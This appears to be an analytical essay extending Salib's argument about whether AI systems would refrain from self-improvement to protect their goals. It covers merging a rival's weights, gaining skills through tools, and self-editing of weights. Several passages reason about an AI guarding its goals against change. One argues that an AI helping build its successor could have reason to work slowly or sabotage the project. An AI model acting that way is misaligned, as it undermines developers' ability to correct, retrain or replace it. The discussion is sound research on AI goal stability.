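Salib writes about self-improvement, but his reasoning can be extended to an AI that wants to acquire a rival's abilities. Suppose system A has its own goal and wants system B's skill at designing chips. If A merges part of B's weights into its own, it can't tell whether that part also serves B's goal. The merged system might use its new skill for B's purposes, or for some mixture of purposes that neither system wanted.

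Taking in a rival's weights is in one way worse than ordinary self-improvement, which risks random drift in an AI's goals. The rival's weights expose the AI to a particular goal that comes with the competence to pursue it, and the rival may have planted that goal on purpose. A and B also probably lack a shared starting point, so A couldn't simply add B's task vector to its own weights. It would have to use distillation, which can still transfer dispositions.

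The danger is smaller in another way, because a chip-design skill doesn't make the merged system smarter at everything, so the original A might still be able to supervise it. Since A runs on ordinary computers, it could copy itself, merge B's skill into the copy, test that copy in a closed environment, and delete it if anything looked wrong. A would only learn about behaviour that its tests could bring out, a limit that human developers also face now.

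### Gaining abilities without changing goals

Salib's argument is weakest for improvements that don't change the AI's weights. An AI can use a calculator, a database or a chess engine without risk to its goals, and it can run faster or on more machines. It could also use a small network with a known function, such as Astra's Breakout network, as a tool without merging it into anything. If system A could turn B's chip-design skill into ordinary code, as Astra and Claude did with the Breakout network, it could gain the skill and nothing else. At present this works only for skills that fit in a program, which excludes most of what makes a leading model worth copying.

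Small changes to the weights are harder to judge because, as emergent misalignment shows, a change meant to be limited can still be unsafe. An AI might still reasonably accept a repair that looks harmless, such as the one that stopped Qwen from looping.

A could also leave B as a separate system and send it chip-design problems, much as a company can hire a lawyer without acquiring the lawyer's knowledge. This would suit A whenever it could check B's work.

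The arrangement has drawbacks, since B learns something about A's plans, can refuse or raise its price, and could hide a flaw in a chip. But these are risks to A's projects and don't change A's goals. This is probably the most damaging objection to the extension of Salib's argument. The objection doesn't apply to abilities that A needs constantly or in secret, or whose results A can't check.

### Developers who improve the AI anyway

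An AI's reluctance matters only if the AI can influence the decision. Today developers decide when to train a model further, and they can change its weights regardless of its preferences. If a company is going to build a stronger system next year anyway, the AI can't preserve the status quo by withholding help. In the terms used above, its p is low, and it may do better to help build the successor and try to influence the successor's goals.

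An AI that helps with research on its successor, and expects the successor to have different goals, could still have a reason to work slowly or sabotage the project. This is an inference from Salib's premises, and it applies only to an AI that has lasting goals and understands its situation.

### An AI that doesn't mind changing

Premise 1 may fail as well. Many theorists expect an AI to protect its goals because keeping them is a useful subgoal for almost any final goal. But a model might have many dispositions and no lasting goal behind them, in which case it would have no goal to protect. Its goals might also end with the current task, so its successor's goals would not matter to it. And some goals do not depend on who carries them out. An AI that wanted the best possible chess to exist would welcome a stronger player, if that player still cared about chess.

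Human behavior doesn't settle the question. People go to university knowing it may change what they value, but few would take a pill that made them brilliant and gave them a stranger's ambitions. An AI that had picked up human attitudes from its training text might make a similar distinction, or it might make none.

### If later systems learn to read weights

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the obstacle to be temporary. They think a sufficiently capable AI could learn to understand and edit its own weights, and then make itself smarter while keeping its goals. If they are right, the obstacle Salib describes would only cause a delay, which might be short.

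The recent pace of progress gives this some support. In the Turing group's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 got 28 of 29 answers right, and by September Astra was writing strong networks. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) also cites an experiment in which a language model with 27 billion weights rewrote its own weights without gradients.

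The improvement in those months, though, was mostly in reading labelled input layers and translating programs. Neither is close to finding a goal in a large network. An AI would also face the same worst-case limits on finding circuits as people do, but it might discover a method that works on its own network.

The edits to Qwen suggest that changing weights and seeing a score go up is much easier than showing that a goal has survived. An AI could therefore become able to improve itself well before it could check how the changes had affected its goals. Salib's reason for holding back would be strongest during that time, but it would restrain only systems that understood it and cared about it.
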